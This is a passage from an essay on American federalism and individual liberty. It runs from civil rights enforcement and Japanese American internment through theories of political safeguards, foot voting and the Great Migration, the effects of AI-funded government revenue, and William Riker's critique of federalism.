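Some of its victims escaped by moving north. For those who stayed, change came from the national government, which acted under pressure from a movement that state and local officials tried to crush. In 1956, Alabama's attorney general obtained a court order that kept the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, out of the state for eight years. Mississippi set up a State Sovereignty Commission, which spied on activists. When Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in Neshoba County in 1964, a deputy sheriff took part, and the national government, rather than the state, prosecuted him.

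The Supreme Court's 1954 order to desegregate schools achieved little by itself. President Eisenhower had to send troops to enforce it in Little Rock, and a decade after the ruling only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederacy attended school with white children. Schools desegregated much faster after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the national government cut off money to segregated schools.

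From 1957 the Justice Department could sue voter registrars who discriminated, but the Supreme Court's opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) describes how badly this worked. Preparing one case could take 6,000 hours of searching through registration records, and a state that lost could switch to a new test. In Dallas County, Alabama, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. This illustrates why Madison had thought courts a poor substitute for the federal veto over state laws that he proposed.

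Activists chose Selma, Alabama, for a voting rights campaign. On March 7, 1965, state troopers and the sheriff's men beat marchers there in front of television cameras. Eight days later, President Johnson asked Congress for a new law, and in August he signed the Voting Rights Act. The act applied special rules to any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. These places had to suspend their tests and get approval from the attorney general or a court in Washington before changing their voting rules. The attorney general could also send federal examiners to register voters there. The approval requirement gave the national government a narrow veto over state and local voting rules, which lasted until the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013.

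In Mississippi, about 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and 59.8 percent were by 1967, according to the US Commission on Civil Rights in *Political Participation* (1968). By the end of 1965, about 250,000 Black southerners had newly registered, roughly a third of them through national examiners. Local officials registered most of the rest, presumably in part because a registrar who refused could now expect an examiner to take over the job.

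Congress used the same method in the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. When local officials refused to do what national law required, it had federal officials do it instead. The commissioners of 1850 returned people to slavery, while the examiners of 1965 enrolled voters. Whether a loss of state leverage is also a loss of liberty therefore depends on which government is violating people's rights.

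### The internment of Japanese Americans

Many lawyers concluded from this history that the national government is the special protector of individual rights, but Amar objects that it can violate them too. The FBI, for instance, wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. while other national officials were enforcing the laws he had campaigned for. In 1964 it also sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

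The clearest case is from the Second World War. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude anyone it chose from military zones. The army used this order to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, around two thirds of them US citizens, and the government held most of them in guarded camps. It did not charge them with a crime or give them a hearing before removing them. Congress made disobeying the army's orders a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld a conviction under that law in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944).

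So all three branches failed, and the states did not step in. California's attorney general, Earl Warren, who later wrote the school desegregation ruling as chief justice, had campaigned for the removal. In April 1942, national officials met western governors in Salt Lake City to discuss letting Japanese Americans resettle freely inland. Most of the governors objected, and several wanted the new arrivals kept under guard. The exception was Ralph Carr of Colorado, who defended the rights of Japanese American citizens and said his state would accept them. He narrowly lost a Senate election that November.

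Braver governors probably could not have stopped the removal. The army had its own soldiers and could hire trains, and the Census Bureau gave it tables showing where Japanese Americans lived. States had no equivalent of the Boston jail to close. Governors could have sued, protested and refused land for camps, which might have slowed the program or made it less popular. But Madison's defense required them to be alarmed by the policy, and most of them shared the fear behind it.

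Hawaii was closer to the fighting than the mainland, and people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of its population. It was also a territory under martial law, without the protections of a state. Yet the army interned only a small fraction of them. The local commander, General Delos Emmons, resisted pressure from Washington for their mass removal, and one of his main reasons was that the islands' economy and defenses needed their labor.

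## From 1954 on: what keeps a national government from absorbing the states

By the time the army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, the states had also lost most of their protection in court. Between 1937 and 1942 the Supreme Court stopped enforcing most limits on what Congress could regulate. In *Understanding Federalism* (1994), the law professor Larry Kramer explains that this happened because almost everyone by 1930 made or bought goods that crossed state lines, and because the Depression was too big for any state to handle alone. But Madison had promised that national powers would be "few and defined". If judges would not hold Congress to that promise, it was unclear what would stop Congress from taking over whatever the states still did.

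According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Flashback Friday*, Columbia law professor Herbert Wechsler argued in his 1954 article "The Political Safeguards of Federalism" that judges did not need to protect the states because national politics already did. States help to choose the people who run the national government. Each has two senators, whatever its population. State legislatures draw the districts for the House of Representatives and set many of the rules on who may vote, and a president needs a majority in the Electoral College, where votes go by state. Politicians who owe their office to a state should hesitate to take away its powers. Wechsler also thought members of Congress habitually saw a national law as an exception that needed a special reason.

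The Supreme Court adopted this theory in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), a dispute over whether a city's transit system had to follow national rules on minimum wages and overtime. In 1976 the Court had ruled that Congress could not impose such rules on the traditional functions of states and cities. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had cast the fifth vote for that ruling, changed sides and wrote the opinion overturning it. He argued that judges had found no workable test for what counted as a traditional function, and that the states' main protection was their part in the national political process.

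As evidence that the process worked, Blackmun noted that in 25 years national grants to states and localities had grown from $7 billion to $96 billion, about a fifth of what those governments spent. He added that Congress had exempted states from several laws that bound private employers, including the main ones on labor relations and workplace safety. This is fair evidence that states could get money and favors from Congress, but weaker evidence that they could protect their independence, because a state that relies on grants is easier to threaten. In 2025, for example, Maine lost food money in a dispute over transgender athletes.

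Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that members of Congress are elected from the states but belong to the national government once they take office. He wrote that the ruling made national politicians "the sole judges of the limits of their own power". *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Federalism Theories* later added the legal objection that the Constitution does not allow courts to review national laws in general while exempting the whole subject of federalism.

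### What was left of Wechsler's list

Kramer agreed with Wechsler that politics protects the states, but he found that the safeguards Wechsler listed did little to protect them. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. Even before then, legislatures had less control over senators than this power suggests. Senators served for six years, while most state legislators faced election every year or two, and a legislature could not recall a senator who ignored its instructions. It could refuse to reelect him, as North Carolina's did to Samuel Johnston after the First Congress, but by then other issues had usually come up.

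The other safeguards had also weakened. Five constitutional amendments and the national voting rights laws had left states with almost no lawful way to use voter qualifications against Congress. Fights over House districts were between local factions, neither of which was defending the state government. The Electoral College made presidential candidates seek votes in many states, but voters now chose the electors, so it did not help a state legislature resist a national law.

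Wechsler's theory also blurs the difference between a state's people and its government. A senator from Iowa has good reason to look after corn growers, and may do so by voting for a national law that overrides the Iowa legislature.

Kramer's criticism goes a little too far, though. The southern senators who blocked bills against lynching were defending their states' powers, because the white voters who elected them wanted them to. So the Senate can protect state powers when a state's voters care enough, but in that case it protected a state's power to oppress people who could not vote.

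### Parties as a link between states and the capital

Kramer thought the political parties were the real protection. He set out the argument in 1994 and returned to it in *Putting the Politics Back Into the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2000). American parties, as he described them, were loose alliances of national, state and local organizations. They cared more about winning than about any program, and no central leadership could give them orders. A candidate for Congress therefore needed help from the party's governor, mayors and local organizers, even those who disagreed with him about policy. Once elected, he needed them again for the next campaign, and they could ask for favors in return. A senator who voted to strip the states of power would be hurting people he depended on, so the arrangement could protect the states even if nobody in it cared about federalism.

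Kramer added another safeguard. Congress could not realistically run all its programs with national officials, so state administrators did much of the work, and this gave them a say in the laws.

However, he also saw that parties had undermined Madison's original defense. Madison expected state legislatures to watch Congress and raise the alarm. But the same voters elect both levels of government, so politicians built organizations that linked the two, and the main political division became the one between parties rather than the one between the states and the national government. As early as 1798, Federalist-controlled state legislatures sided with a Federalist Congress over the Sedition Act.

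Party ties can therefore help states influence the national government or help the national government control the states. In a loose party, senators need governors and so have reason to listen to their complaints. If voters mainly follow the president, however, governors need the president's support and come under pressure to follow orders. Kramer noted in 1994 that state and local parties were losing strength and that national committees were gaining control, though he still thought American parties were very decentralized by international standards.

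### When a threat to retaliate works

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast argue that a federation lasts only if both the national government and the states have an incentive to keep to its rules. A 1997 draft of the paper explains why this is hard. A weak national government cannot stop states from leaving the costs of defense to their neighbors. One strong enough to stop them may also be strong enough to take their powers, so solving either problem tends to make the other worse.

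States can deter a strong national government if they threaten to retaliate together, for example by withholding staff, money or cooperation. To do this they must agree on what counts as a violation, and a written constitution helps by giving them a shared standard. If each state judged for itself when the national government had gone too far, only a few would retaliate at a time, and the national government could deal with them separately.

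A little arithmetic shows when the threat is large enough. Suppose the national government gains G once by encroaching on the states, and loses L in every later period because they retaliate. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight its leaders give to the next period compared with the present one. They count the first loss as δL, the one after it as δ²L, and so on. Encroaching does not pay as long as

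G < δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ)

If G = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.9 (numbers invented for illustration), the threat is worth 0.9 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 18. That is more than 10, so the states keep their powers. If half the states side with the president's party and refuse to retaliate, L falls to 1 and the threat is worth only 9. The national government then gains by encroaching, even though the constitution hasn't changed and the other half of the states would still retaliate.

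In this example, the divided states can still deter any encroachment worth less than 9, but no longer those worth between 9 and 18. To stop the one worth 10, they need L to be at least 1.11. If all fifty states could do equal damage, 28 of them would have to take part. But a few large states might do more damage than many small ones, so it matters which states take part as well as how many.

Impatient leaders are harder to deter. If δ were 0.8, the threat from all fifty states would be worth only 8, and it would fail even if the states weren't divided by party. A president in a final term might be this impatient, unless he cared what happened to his party afterwards. L would also fall if the national government found a cheap replacement for the state officials it relies on, which AI might one day provide.

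The formula assumes that states will carry out their threat. States that retaliate may lose grants or disrupt services for their own residents, while states that stay out share the benefit if the national government backs down, so each state would rather leave retaliation to others. The 1997 draft finds that larger groups of states have more trouble sustaining voluntary cooperation. That finding concerns contributions to shared goods such as defense, but a joint defense of state powers has the same problem.

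The damage retaliation does also makes it a poor answer to small violations, as the political scientist Jenna Bednar argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2012). If the national government takes ten small steps instead of one step ten times as large, the states may decide each time that the step is not worth a fight, and end up losing just as much. This is close to what Brutus predicted in 1788, but the theory of deterrence explains it better than he did, by showing why the states might let it pass even if they saw exactly what was happening.

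### Several imperfect safeguards

Since no single safeguard is good enough, Bednar proposes combining them. *The Robust Federation* (2009) argues that courts, parties and voters deal with different violations, punish them to different degrees, and fail in different circumstances. A court can strike down a minor overreach that no governor would start a crisis over. In 1992, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that would have made New York take ownership of low-level radioactive waste if the state had not arranged for its disposal. Voters can take control of Congress away from a president's party, which no court can do.

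Bednar had earlier explained, in *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government* (2002), why the checks Madison relied on protect the states less well than they protect other things. Congress, the president and the national courts sometimes have reason to set aside their disagreements and compete with the states, because all three belong to the government that would gain power. Elections have a different weakness, since voters cannot say on a ballot how they want power divided. Someone who votes for a senator because of health care may get one who overrides the state on policing. Bednar concluded that people who trust in Madison's checks undervalue the courts.

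The courts may not be independent enough to keep the national government from absorbing the states. Sanford Levinson, a law professor in Texas, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Litigation v. Politics* (2025) that rulings on federalism depend in the long run on which presidents appoint the justices. He also shows that the two parties easily trade positions. Conservatives celebrated the anticommandeering rule in the 1990s, when it limited laws that liberals liked, and liberals now rely on it to keep state police out of immigration enforcement.

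Bednar's combination of safeguards works best if they fail at different times. A party that holds the presidency and Congress, has appointed most of the justices and controls half the statehouses can make several safeguards fail at once. This seems to be the most serious problem partisanship poses for the theory.

The political theorist Jacob Levy stresses that people may defend their state or province because they feel they belong to it, a motive that calculations of gain and loss leave out. In a passage quoted by *Divided Publius* (2007), he writes that *The Federalist* "builds loyalty to the states into the constitutional structure". Such loyalty makes retaliation more credible, because loyal people will put up with some of the hardship it brings. It can also cut across party lines. Quebec's provincial parties are separate from the national ones, and a premier who gave up powers over language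 to please Ottawa would face opposition at home.

American states have less local loyalty to draw on. *Divided Publius* suggests that in a mobile society people may identify more with the nation than with the state they happen to live in. Loyalty to a province can also harm people the majority does not see as belonging there, as it harmed Black southerners.

### Party loyalty since 2025

The conflicts between Washington and the states in 2025 and 2026 have been a hard test for the theories of Wechsler and Kramer. They described channels through which local interests were supposed to reach national politicians. *Agonistic Federalism* concludes that these channels no longer explain how the two levels of government deal with each other. The parties have become national organizations with fairly consistent ideologies and do little to represent particular states. Elections for state and even local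 office increasingly follow presidential results.

This largely explains why allied politicians kept quiet. A Republican governor or member of Congress who defended state powers against a Republican president would have risked his own voters' anger to help states run by Democrats. Allies may also have something to lose. During the pandemic in 2020, Florida, with a Republican governor, got everything it requested from the national stockpile of medical supplies, while Michigan, with a Democratic governor, got less than it asked for. A national government that can reward its allies in this way gives them a reason not to join others in opposing it.

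Texas went further than keeping quiet and redrew its House districts after President Trump demanded, in the summer of 2025, a map that would elect five more Republicans. Democratic legislators left the state to prevent a vote, but the legislature passed the new map that August. Wechsler had counted the drawing of districts among the states' protections against the national government, but Texas used it to strengthen the president's hold on Congress.

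Party loyalty has limits, however. In December 2025 Indiana's senate, which had a large Republican majority, voted down a similar plan that Trump had pressed for. This is one case, but it suggests that an allied state may refuse what the president asks of it, even if it says nothing when he confronts other states.

Partisanship also gives states run by the opposing party a strong reason to fight. The law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen has argued that states give a party that is out of power nationally a place to regroup and compete. In the example, an L of 2 may never have been realistic, because states with no partisan quarrel seldom want an expensive fight with Washington. An L of 1 from angry opponents may be more dependable. *Agonistic Federalism* cites the political scientist Paul Posner, who found in 2007 that under George W. Bush the national government had overridden state tax laws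 at a faster pace and imposed mandates on subjects from land use to nuclear safety. *Agonistic Federalism* describes this as mild by recent standards and short of all-out conflict. That is some evidence that the states slowly lost power even when relations were quieter.

Partisan resistance probably cannot protect state powers for long, because each party's states defend them mainly when the other party holds the presidency. A president who wins a new power over the states passes it to his successor, whose allies then have less reason to object. The Ford School's *Can federalism help overcome polarization* reports that Bednar has called on policymakers to reject partisanship, but her theory implies that they will need an incentive to do so.

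Voters could give control of Congress to the president's opponents, who would have a motive to check him, and that may help the states that are fighting him. Levinson wrote in August 2025 that most liberals put more hope in the 2026 elections than in the Supreme Court. But a vote against the president's party does not show whether voters want stronger states or just a different party in charge of the national government.

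## From 1956 on: moving away as a protection against bad government

A family that dislikes its state's government can leave without waiting for a court, a governor or an election. Supporters of federalism argue that this option, known as foot voting, protects those who leave and also makes governments treat everyone better, because officials fear losing residents.

The idea began as an answer to a problem in economics. A government cannot easily find out how much people want public goods such as policing, because people have a reason to understate it if they expect to be taxed according to their answer. The economist Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. Parents who want good schools pick a town that spends on them, and golfers may pick one with a municipal course. The more towns there are,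 and the more they differ, the closer each household can get to what it wants.

His model assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers and charges, and have many towns to choose from. Jobs don't limit their choice, because he imagines that everyone lives on dividends, and no town's services help or harm its neighbors. Each town has an ideal size, set by a limit such as the length of its beach, and tries to attract residents when it is below that size and lose them when it is above.

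Tiebout knew these assumptions were extreme. He granted that moving costs money and that towns affect each other, for example when one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease or neglects its policing. He also noted that the argument applies less strongly to states. This matters for federalism because a household that changes towns can often keep its jobs and friends, while one that changes states usually can't.

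Tiebout's "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" is about services, with little on rights. Tiebout lists "implicit agreements among realtors" among the ways a town can hold its population steady. In 1956 such agreements often kept Black families out of white neighborhoods, and moving protects people only if a better place will let them in.

### What a move is worth

Suppose a local policy costs a household $3,000 a year for ten years. If the household discounts future money at 5 percent a year, the loss is worth

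3,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $23,165

today. Leaving pays only if the move costs less than that, counting lost wages and distance from relatives as well as the truck. The same arithmetic shows how much a government can get away with. If moving would cost the household $50,000, the policy could take almost $6,500 a year before leaving became worthwhile.

Now suppose the national government imposes the $3,000 loss everywhere. If the household moved to another state, it would pay for the move and still lose $3,000 a year. Moving helps against a national abuse only if some states obstruct the abuse or refuse to help enforce it. Even then, moving to one of those states may not be enough. After the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people who had escaped slavery and reached Boston were still in danger there, and many went on to Canada.

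Foot voting within a country therefore protects people mainly against state and local governments, and it partly depends on the national government to keep state borders open. California convicted Fred Edwards of bringing his wife's unemployed brother into the state from Texas, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1941.

If buyers know that a town's policy will cost them $3,000 a year, they will offer perhaps $23,000 less for its houses, so a homeowner who sells to escape the policy still bears the loss. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2001 that this gives local governments power over homeowners even when moving itself is free.

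### Competition for residents, and who leaves first

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that competition between states can partly replace a constitutional limit on taxation. They assumed that a government wants as much revenue as it can get and that elections restrain it only weakly. But if people and capital can move, a state that raises taxes without offering more in return will lose some of them. Brennan and Buchanan also saw that states could escape this competition by having the national government collect a uniform tax and share the money, much as a cartel fixes prices.

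Their theory predicts that more decentralized countries will have smaller governments. In 1985 Wallace Oates looked for this pattern across countries and American states and did not find it. In 2003 the political scientist Jonathan Rodden found that government grew more slowly where local governments raised their own taxes, but faster where they spent grants from the central government. This supports the claim about taxes, though a small government does not always respect rights.

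Competition can also extend rights. Amar suggests that Wyoming may have given women the vote partly to persuade more of them to move there. But a government will compete only for people it wants. A state majority that wants to be rid of a religious minority will count each departure as a success.

Albert Hirschman raised a different problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or a government can leave (exit), or stay and complain, protest or vote (voice). Leaving is often easier, and the people who care most about quality may go first, so the pressure to improve weakens. Hirschman described how Nigeria's railways kept performing badly after the customers who would have complained most switched to trucks. The railways could survive without them because the state covered the losses. Public schools can decline in the same way when the most demanding parents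 choose private ones. Some rulers use exit deliberately to weaken opposition. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

The law professor Ilya Somin replies, in effect, that voice is weaker than its admirers think. One vote has perhaps a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Somin argues in *Free to Move* (2020) that foot voters have a much better reason to learn, because each household's decision determines where it will live. He seems right about incentives, but someone choosing between Ohio and Texas may study wages and house prices carefully and never look at either state's record on police misconduct.

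Perhaps only some movers need to be well informed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* draws on a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority who compare towns can put pressure on local governments, just as careful shoppers keep prices down for everyone. But if those movers are mostly well off, governments may compete to please them and neglect poorer residents.

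### The Great Migration

Between the 1910s and 1970, about six million Black Americans left the South, mostly for northern and western cities. This migration is the best American example of people escaping a government that oppressed them, and Somin uses it to show that even people with little schooling can make informed choices. The migrants learned about the North from relatives' letters, Black newspapers such as the *Chicago Defender*, and agents recruiting for northern employers. Higher wages also drew them, so nobody can say how many would have left for political freedom alone.

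Southern governments tried to stop the migrants. The Supreme Court had already upheld a Georgia tax of $500 per county on agents who recruited workers for jobs outside the state. During the First World War, the city of Macon, Georgia, raised its license fee for such agents to $25,000 and required recommendations from ten ministers, ten manufacturers and 25 businessmen. In Greenville, Mississippi, police dragged migrants off trains. These efforts are good evidence that exit threatened the cheap labor that the South's white leaders valued.

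The threat also made them treat Black residents a little better. Some employers raised wages, and some towns promised better schools. The economic historian Robert Margo argued in 1991 that fear of losing Black workers helped limit how far southern officials neglected Black schools. But disfranchisement and segregation lasted half a century after the migration began.

One reason may be that landowners who lost workers could buy machines instead of offering better terms. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black workers out of the counties it covered. Landowners there later mechanized more than those in similar counties that had stayed dry.

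The migration had a larger effect through voting, because those who left could vote in states such as Illinois and New York. Alvaro Calderon, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini found in 2023 that arrivals between 1940 and 1970 increased support for the Democratic Party and civil rights activism in the northern and western counties that received them. That helped build the national majority for the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Hirschman's warning hardly applied, because most migrants had no vote in the South to give up.

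### Fewer moves, and the evidence from abortion laws

Americans move much less than they used to. About 11 percent changed homes in 2024, the lowest share since records began in 1948, compared with 20 percent in the 1960s, according to Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025). Most of these moves were within a state. Maria Gatea's *Interstate Migration Slows Down Overall* reports that only 2.1 percent of Americans crossed a state line that year. The population is aging, and older people move less, but the Richmond Fed's *Why Is Geographic Mobility Declining?* shows that interstate moves fell in every age group between 1996 and 2024. Moving may have recovered somewhat since then. CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* reports a 12.1 percent rise in household moves of all kinds in the 2025 census survey.

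Olney and Thompson (2024) found in *The Determinants of Declining Internal Migration* that high local house prices no longer push people out as they did several decades ago. Many households that would once have left an expensive area now stay, which suggests that people aren't moving less simply because more of them like where they live. If high housing costs no longer make people move, a bad law probably has to harm them a great deal before they leave.

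Some people do choose where to live based on policy. *Migration Responses to State Abortion Policy* (Molina, Siegal and Choi, 2026) reviews earlier studies of this. One found that gay men became more likely to move to American states that had legalized same-sex marriage. Another found that immigrants avoided Italian towns whose mayors belonged to anti-immigration parties.

The Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision of June 2022, which let states ban abortion, created a larger test. In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2025) compared 13 states that banned abortion with 25 that protected it or left it legal. They counted address changes filed with the Postal Service from July 2018 to June 2023, and weighted the comparison states so that their earlier trends matched those of the ban states.

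They estimate that over the following year these states lost an average of 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter because of the bans, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.9. That comes to about 128,700 people in a year, or 0.17 percent of the states' population. The effect was larger for people living alone than for families, and came entirely from permanent moves. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which opposes the bans, helped fund the research. The design looks sound, but the interval runs from a trivial effect to one nearly twice the estimate.

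Evidence from housing markets is consistent with this. In EconoFact's *Do State Abortion Bans Affect Housing Markets?* (2026), the same researchers estimate that the bans lowered rents by an average of 2.2 percent between July 2022 and June 2025, and by 4.0 percent in the last year of that period. The effects on house prices were smaller and less certain. Lower rents mean that landlords bear some of the cost of the policy, which might give them a reason to lobby against it. Lower rents also partly compensate tenants who stay, which makes leaving less attractive.

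Molina and colleagues studied an earlier and milder change, the bans on abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy that many states adopted between 2006 and 2019. They used census surveys to track moves between each pair of states, adjusting for differences in jobs, population and politics. After a state adopted a ban, about 9 percent fewer people moved in, but residents were no more likely to leave. Men responded about as much as women, and women over 65 responded too. This suggests that many people avoided these states because they disliked their politics, not because they expected to need protection from the law.

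This is a problem for the claim that exit protects liberty. The people the law affected most directly already lived in the state, and most of them stayed. People who decide not to move to a state put some pressure on it, but they also vote elsewhere, which may leave its politics more one-sided. Surveys are also a poor guide to where people will live. In a 2024 survey that Dench and colleagues cite, 62 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they would probably or definitely not live in a state that banned abortion, yet millions of people that age do.

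### Whether governments funded by AI would still want residents

Competition for residents works only if governments want to keep them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove much of governments' reason to do so. They write that governments invest in schools, courts and roads largely because productive people pay taxes and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come from the companies that own it. Governments would then resemble rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and often neglect their people.

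*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument about tax revenue, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes from it that governments should tax AI use soon, while they still have a reason to spend the money on citizens. These works are about national governments and their citizens, but the argument extends easily to states that compete for residents.

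Suppose a household pays its state and local governments $9,000 a year and uses $7,000 of services. If it leaves, those governments lose $2,000 a year. If AI then takes over the household's jobs and its taxes fall to $3,000, its departure saves them $4,000. A government that cared only about its budget would now want the family to leave, and would try to attract data centers instead.

States already compete for data centers, and so far they have given up much of the revenue that, according to the argument, will replace what their taxpayers pay. Progress and Poverty, a newsletter that advocates harder bargaining by local governments, reports that Virginia's tax exemption for data centers cost the state $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, while officials in 2008 had expected it to cost about $1.5 million a year. But Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026)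 reports that Ohio and other states have considered ending exemptions for new sites. It also reports that some politicians want to tax data centers to pay for cuts in income and property taxes, which suggests that those politicians still care what residents think.

Residents have also stopped projects. The Washington Examiner's *Data centers generate billions. So why is your tax bill going up?* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of adults opposed a data center near them, and a count of at least 75 projects delayed or blocked in the first three months of the year. These residents are using voice, which works because they can still vote out local officials.

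The experience of oil-producing countries suggests that the source of a government's revenue matters, but that political power can matter more. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and is among the best places in the world to live. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine attribute this to its strong democracy and honest civil service, which existed before the oil. They also compare two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who trace such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people once AI could watch for unrest and drones could put it down.

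American states are a closer comparison. Alaska has depended largely on oil for decades, and since 1982 it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Politicians who cut the dividend put their careers at some risk. But Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe examined 73 years of data on the states in *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008) and found that those more dependent on natural resources had slower growth and less competitive elections. So resource money can weaken democracy even in a state whose people are free to leave.

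States would also keep some reasons to want residents who pay no tax, since seats in the House of Representatives and much national grant money depend on population. But a state could get both while treating its people badly.

Places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers already provide a large share of tax revenue, allow an early test of the argument. If it is right, then as that share rises, these places should allow fewer new homes and spend less on schools than similar counties, and their officials should worry less about people leaving. Continued spending on residents and cuts to residents' taxes would count against the argument. Loudoun has used the money for parks and police equipment, but this is only weak evidence against the argument because the county still needs human workers and its leaders still face elections.

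AI could also change how easily people move. Tiebout had to assume that everyone lived on dividends, because jobs tie people to places. If AI ended most jobs and people received an income they could take anywhere, they would be freer to leave a bad government than Americans have ever been. But if the income came from their state, as Alaska's dividend does, they would lose it by leaving.

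## 1964: Riker's case against federalism, and the record since

The six million Black Americans who left the South used a freedom that federalism's defenders prize, the freedom to move to another state. But federalism had also protected the power that southern governments held over them. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, made that protection central to his judgment of American federalism. In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance*, published in 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, he argued that politicians do not create federations to protect liberty and that federations do not reliably protect it.

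### A bargain about armies

Riker thought federations begin as military bargains. The politicians who propose one want to expand their territory without conquest, usually to face an enemy or to prepare for aggression of their own. The politicians who accept it give up some independence for the same reasons. Wikisum's *Riker*, student notes on his 1975 restatement of the theory, lists these as the two conditions he considered necessary for any successful federation. The American case fits well, since in 1787 British troops still held forts on American soil and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade.

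Other cases fit Riker's theory less well. Belgium changed from a unitary country into a federation by 1993 to keep its Dutch and French speakers together, and it faced no military threat at the time. Also, most governments in history have had some enemy, so finding one when each federation formed is weak evidence for the theory.

Even if Riker was right about why federations form, their origins do not determine what they do later. The framers of the US Constitution wanted a national government that could tax and fight, but sixty years later Massachusetts used its powers under that constitution to deny slave catchers the use of its jails.

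### Free countries without federalism, and federations without freedom

Riker also compared countries. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives Riker's two main examples. Britain was free but centralized, while Brazil under Getúlio Vargas was a federation and a dictatorship, so federalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom.

That is true, but it disproves only the strongest claims for federalism, such as Hamilton's that the states would give complete security. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it still causes many cases. Brazil is also an awkward example for Riker. Vargas replaced elected governors with his own appointees, and in 1937 his government burned the state flags at a public ceremony. The states had failed to stop him, as Riker would point out, but Vargas evidently thought it worthwhile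 to end their self-government.

Franz Neumann, a labor lawyer who had fled Nazi Germany, had reached a similar view in "Federalism and Freedom: A Critique" (1955). He argued that federalism does not inherently favor freedom, and that its effects depend on the political and social forces that use it.

German history supports him, because the states' self-government protected the Nazis in Bavaria and did not stop them in Prussia. In 1922 Prussia banned the Nazi Party but Bavaria did not, so Hitler could go on building his movement in Munich. Ten years later Prussia, with about three fifths of the country's people and a government loyal to the republic, looked like the strongest barrier to a dictatorship. In July 1932 the national chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed that government by emergency decree. Its ministers went to court instead of using their police, and the following January Hitler's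 government took control of the police.

### Freedom for whom

Riker begins his most original argument by asking whose freedom federalism protects. Local opponents can block what the national majority wants, so it can't be the majority's. A minority does gain, because federalism lets it make policy in its own territory even after it has failed to persuade others, whereas free speech gives it only the chance to persuade them. White segregationists were such a minority, outnumbered in the nation but in control of southern state governments.

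Sometimes it makes sense to give a minority that much. As Magazinnik presents it, Riker's test is to leave a matter to local governments when

U + D + E ≤ 0

U is the gain from having one rule everywhere, including preventing harm that spills over from one state to another. D is the cost of reaching a national decision, and E is the cost of enforcing it on people who object, both written as negative numbers. Suppose U = 10, D = −3 and E = −4. The sum is 3, so the country should have a national rule. But if the objectors resist twice as hard, E becomes −8, the sum falls to −1, and the states should decide instead.

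This result is disturbing because it lets a local majority earn the right to oppress people by being determined enough. The test also seems to miss most of the harm. The harm Alabama did to its own Black residents was not a spillover into other states, so it would hardly count in U unless somebody added it.

Riker instead asked which minority benefits from federalism and what that minority does with its power. He thought the answer for the United States was plain, and he ended the book with it: "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism." This conclusion is specific to the United States. By the same standard, someone who wants French to survive in Quebec has a reason to approve of federalism in Canada.

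Riker softened this view after the civil rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* (2022). His account of how the federal system works seems to have changed less than his judgment of it, since *The Development of American Federalism* (1987) gathers thirty years of his work around the theme of continuity.

In 1969 Riker argued instead that federalism has very little effect on how people are governed. If he was right, it deserves neither blame for Jim Crow nor credit for resisting it. Vincent Ostrom replied in 1973 that Riker's view of politics was too mechanical, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. The Voting Rights Act is a more concrete objection. It shifted final authority over voter registration in Mississippi from the state to the federal government, and within two years most Black adults there could vote.

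### Would a national rule have been better?

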